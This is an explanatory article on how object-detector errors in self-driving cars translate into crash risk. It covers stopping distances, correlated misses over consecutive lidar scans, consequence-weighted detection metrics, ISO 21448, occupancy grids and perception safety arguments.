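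If the detector labels a pole as a person, the planner has to allow for a pedestrian stepping into the road. The car may slow down or stop unnecessarily, which mainly endangers the people behind it. A driver following 15 m behind at 50 km/h, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, covers 21 m before braking, so the cars collide if both brake equally hard to a stop.

Tracking does not reliably prevent this. *Learnable Online Graph Representations for 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2021) reports that its tracker easily handled isolated false alarms but could not recognise persistent ones caused by physical structures or reflections. Motro and Ghosh had some success by tracking suspected false objects separately, assuming that these stay still and disappear when the car's viewing angle changes. With a strong lidar detector, this raised a standard tracking score for vehicles from 81.4 to 86.6. The method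 may work less well for poles, which look much the same from every side.

The opposite error, treating a person as a pole, makes the planner predict that the person will stay still. Most car-mounted detectors have no pole class, so this would usually happen when the detector misses the person and another program reports an unidentified stationary object. Someone standing 1 m from the car's path can step into it in 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 10 m.

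### How early the car has to find a person

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers before braking begins plus the braking distance:

d = *v t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 7 + 16 = 23 m to stop. At 72 km/h (20 m/s) it needs 10 + 33 = 43 m. The table shows what happens when the detector first finds a person standing in the car's path at a given distance.

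| First detected at | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 72 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | stops 27 m short | stops 7 m short |
| 40 m | stops 17 m short | hits at 23 km/h |
| 30 m | stops 7 m short | hits at 46 km/h |
| 20 m | hits at 22 km/h | hits at 60 km/h |
| 10 m | hits at 45 km/h | hits at 72 km/h |

At 50 km/h, failing to detect the person at 40 m does no harm if the detector finds them by 23 m. After that, each further tenth of a second of delay brings the car 1.4 m closer before it brakes. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, even a perfect detector reduces the impact speed only from 50 to 45 km/h. The car could avoid that collision only by steering away or by having driven more slowly past the van.

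Benchmarks don't always test detection at the distances a car needs to stop. nuScenes stops scoring pedestrians at 40 m, so a detector could have a perfect score and still detect people too late for a car at 72 km/h to stop. The original PointPillars network for pedestrians reaches 48 m, which leaves less than a quarter of a second to spare at that speed.

Wet or icy roads increase the stopping distance further. Feifel and colleagues assume a friction coefficient of 0.3, which limits braking to about 2.9 m/s². The car then needs 40 m to stop from 50 km/h and 78 m from 72 km/h. At 80 m, a 32-beam lidar gets about one return per sweep from a pedestrian.

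### Five missed scans in a row

A detector that misses a person in one scan can often still detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later. If it misses 15% of people in each scan and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the same person five times in a row is 0.15⁵, or about 0.00008. If it always misses the same people, the probability is 0.15.

A simple model covers the cases in between. Let *s* be the probability that the detector misses a person it also missed in the previous scan. The probability of five misses in a row is 0.15 × *s*⁴. The overall miss rate is 15% in every row of the table.

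| Probability of another miss after a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (independent) | 1.2 scans | 0.00008 |
| 50% | 2 scans | 0.009 |
| 80% | 5 scans | 0.06 |
| 90% | 10 scans | 0.10 |
| 100% (fully dependent) | no end | 0.15 |

At ten scans per second, a detector that misses a person in five consecutive scans misses them for half a second. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h goes from 25 m away, where it could still have stopped in time, to 18 m away. If it detects the person only then, it hits them at 28 km/h.

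Misses can be far from independent. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a nuScenes scene in which the fusion detector BEVFusion missed a vehicle directly ahead in 38 consecutive labelled frames, or about 19 seconds. BEVFusion found 60% of cars in the paper's test, so if its misses were independent, the chance of 38 in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion. But the detector may have detected the vehicle for some or all of that time and placed it inaccurately. Under the paper's 2 m rule, a box that was always 2.1 m out of place would also count as 38 misses.

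Motro and Ghosh describe detections at nearby times as "highly correlated", but allowing for persistent misses raised their tracking score by only 0.2 points with the strong lidar detector. They suggest that few unexpected misses were left because the tracker already accounted for occlusion. If so, much of the correlation comes from objects that block the view, which a tracker can partly anticipate. Their test covered vehicles in ten KITTI scenes, so the result may not apply to pedestrians.

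In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted the same kind of two-state model to nuScenes data, with separate probabilities for each zone around the car and each level of occlusion. They ran Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, with lidar alone, a camera alone and all sensors. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, so the model describes dependence between misses over that interval. Scans a tenth of a second apart are more alike, so misses in them are probably more dependent. There appears to be no published scan-to-scan estimate of *s* for pedestrians.

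### Measures that weight errors by consequence

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, replace the equal weighting of ordinary recall with a weight between 0 and 1 for each object. The weight combines the object's distance *d*, how close it will come to the car if neither changes velocity (*r*), and the time until then (*τ*):

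κ_d = max(0, 1 − *d*² / *D*²), κ_r = max(0, 1 − *r*² / *R*²), κ_t = max(0, 1 − *τ*² / *T*²)

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

The user chooses the limits *D*, *R* and *T*. Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the objects found divided by the true weight of all objects. The weights of the found objects are calculated from the detector's own estimates of position and velocity. Reliability-weighted precision applies the same idea to false alarms, so a person falsely detected directly ahead lowers the score more than one far to the side.

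Suppose a car at 50 km/h approaches one person standing in its path 25 m ahead and another 30 m ahead and 8 m to the side. The detector finds only the second person, so ordinary recall is 50%. With limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 seconds, the missed person has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, so safety-weighted recall is 0%. With limits of 50 m, 10 m and 4 seconds, the second person's weight rises to 0.93 and the score to 48%. The choice of limits can therefore determine whether the score shows that the detector missed the person in the car's path.

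The formulas have two other weaknesses. Any object on an exact collision course gets the full weight, whether it is 5 m or 50 m away. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) uses a linear combination of the three weights, which can avoid this. Safety-weighted recall can also reach 100% when the detector misses an object. For example, if a detector finds an object with a true weight of 0.5 but overestimates that weight as 0.8, and misses another object with a weight of 0.3, recall is 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 100%.

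Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on cars in the nuScenes dataset, seven of them lidar detectors related to PointPillars. With a matching distance of 4 m, the ranking differed from the one by ordinary AP for 1,425 of the 1,500 combinations of limits they tried. Many detectors had nearly equal scores, so small changes could reorder them. At 1 m, for example, the detector with the highest ordinary AP led another by 0.2 points but trailed it by 0.4 points under one of the weightings that changed the ranking most.

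#### How hard the car would have to brake

Kaul and colleagues measure consequences in physical units. For a stationary object at distance *R* and a reaction time *t* of 0.3 seconds, the required braking is

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *v t*))

The severity of a miss is the hardest braking the car needs while the miss lasts. A car at 50 km/h that doesn't detect a person until 40 m away must brake at 2.7 m/s², which is rated moderate. At 25 m it must brake at 4.6 m/s², which is rated critical, and at 20 m at 6.1 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The severity of a false alarm is the average braking multiplied by its duration. A pole 40 m ahead that is mistaken for a person for 0.2 seconds slows the car by about 0.5 m/s. If the error lasts a full second, the car slows by at least 2.7 m/s.

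The results for nuScenes cars show why counts alone can mislead.

| System | Missed tracks | Critical misses | False tracks | Total needless speed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii with AB3DMOT tracker (lidar) | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion (lidar and cameras) | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint detected more nonexistent cars than the Megvii system but caused a third less needless braking, because its false alarms generally affected driving less. BEVFusion had by far the fewest false alarms but the most critical misses. All three used a confidence threshold of 0.1, but the same score can reflect different levels of certainty in different detectors, so a lower threshold might have reduced BEVFusion's misses.

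Depending on the system and dataset, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the critical level. Most of the remaining errors were not emergencies either. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the path of the car using the detector, typically more than 20 m to the side. They were rated critical because the program checks whether two vehicles could physically meet but does not account for lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend the measures for finding cases worth closer study, not for certifying safety. They tested only cars and trucks.

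#### Which people to count, and which labels to forgive

Feifel and colleagues calculate separate miss rates for pedestrians who are nearby and clearly visible, visible but distant, hidden by objects, hidden by other people, or hidden by both. They score each group by the geometric mean of its miss rates at nine levels of false alarms per image. One version of the score counts only "ghost" detections, which have no pedestrian nearby, as false alarms, because these disturb driving more than a second box on a real person.

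Researchers trained 44 camera detectors and looked for a confidence threshold at which each would find all 348 nearby, visible pedestrians in the test images. Seven detectors missed one pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01. Even the type of detector with the fewest ghost detections at its lowest miss rate produced about one for every two images. The test estimates distance from a person's height in the image, so a child 1.1 m tall counts as near only within about 14 m, compared with 22 m for an adult. A similar test for lidar could use measured distance instead. The nearby group also leaves out a person stepping out from behind a van, who may be in the most danger.

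Peri and colleagues argue that labelling a child as an adult is better than missing the child, so their partial-credit AP can ignore false alarms on related classes. But the metric groups bicycles with vehicles, so it penalizes a bicycle box on a pedestrian as much as one on a traffic cone. Grouping objects by how they move would suit driving better. It would distinguish a pole labelled as a person, which may cause needless braking, from a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist, which may cause a wrong forecast of the pedestrian's movement.

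### How ISO 21448 treats these errors

ISO 21448 is the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A detector that labels a pole as a person usually falls under this standard. Faults such as loose wires and crashed programs fall under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars.

Under ISO 21448, developers trace a hazard from a weakness in the system, through the conditions that expose it, to the car's behaviour and the possible harm. In the pole example, the weakness is that the detector cannot reliably tell narrow upright objects apart. The triggering condition might be a pole close to the kerb on a road that slopes upwards. The hazardous behaviour is sudden braking, and the harm is a collision with the car behind.

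A developer could address detector errors without improving the detector, by adding a sensor, making the car brake more gently until a second source confirms the person, or keeping the car off certain roads. Each remedy needs its own check, since the car would also brake more gently for a real pedestrian who hasn't yet been confirmed.

The standard also divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, and must search for unknown ones. Benchmark errors and simulations like those of Patel and Jung can help find conditions in which a detector does badly, but they don't measure the resulting risk, which also depends on how often those conditions occur and what the rest of the car does.

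### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid driving into an object without identifying it. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. A cell is free if laser beams pass through it and occupied if they return from something above the ground. A person still occupies cells even if the detector misses them or labels them as a cyclist or a pole.

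*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) uses such a grid to check the main perception system. Occupied cells without a detection box suggest a missed object, and a box on free cells suggests a false alarm. The grid needs data from a separate sensor, because a reflection in glass could otherwise create both the false box and the occupied cells. The check cannot correct a pole labelled as a person, since the pole does occupy the space.

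Class-free detection reduces the dependence on labels most when an object is already in the car's path. The Cruise car started braking for occupied space after it had lost the pedestrian's label. For a person at the kerb, the car still needs to predict how they will move. A program can estimate speed from the movement of occupied cells, but this doesn't help when the person is standing still, and a car that slowed for every stationary object beside the road would make little progress in a city. At long range, a grid also has too few returns to distinguish a person from noise.

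An ordinary detector is a poor substitute for class-free detection. In the study by Soum-Fontez and colleagues, CenterPoint produced a matching box for 50.2% of objects from the classes it had learned but only 24.1% of objects from other classes. Their program can mark an existing box as "unknown" but cannot find an object that has no box.

*TRIM* (2026) instead monitors the detector's internal activity over several frames and flags a frame when the detector has probably missed something within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. It doesn't locate the missed object, so a car could respond by slowing down but not by steering around the object.

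### Can detector scores support a safety claim?

Nobody can test a whole car in every situation, but developers can divide the problem into parts, measure each part and combine the results. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety argument of this kind for perception. It starts from a dangerous action, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car, and identifies the sequence of errors that could cause it. For example, if a detector repeatedly misplaces the oncoming car, the software may estimate the wrong speed. The developer then has to use the errors in single frames to derive a limit on the probability of the whole sequence.

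Benchmark scores are weakest at that last step. Suppose a car meets a person in its path once every 1,000 km, and five misses in a row always lead to a collision. With a miss rate of 15% and independent misses, a collision would occur about once every 13 million km. If the probability of another miss after a miss is 80%, a collision would occur about once every 16,000 km, even though the detector's recall is the same.

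*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calculates how perception failures and late detections change the probability of an accident over time. Developers can use such a model to find which assumptions matter most, but its result is only as accurate as the failure rates they put in.

In the 2020 paper, Piazzoni and his co-authors make the more basic objection that perception and planning can be adequate only in combination. One planner may handle false alarms well and wrong classes badly, while another may do the reverse, so no single perception score can be right for both.

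Their 2023 simulations, which ran each test 500 times in Apollo with the fitted error models, support this. In one test, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. The car hit the person or came within 1 m of them in 99.2% of runs with camera errors, but in none with lidar errors or the errors of all sensors combined. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but it failed because it placed the person so inaccurately that the planner did not foresee the collision.

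The lidar result offers limited reassurance, because zero failures in 500 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The model also used the same detection rates for pedestrians as for much larger vehicles, and it included no false alarms or misclassifications. A model fitted separately to pedestrians and cyclists, with misses measured from scan to scan, would be a much stronger test of whether a lidar detector's errors are acceptable for a particular planner.
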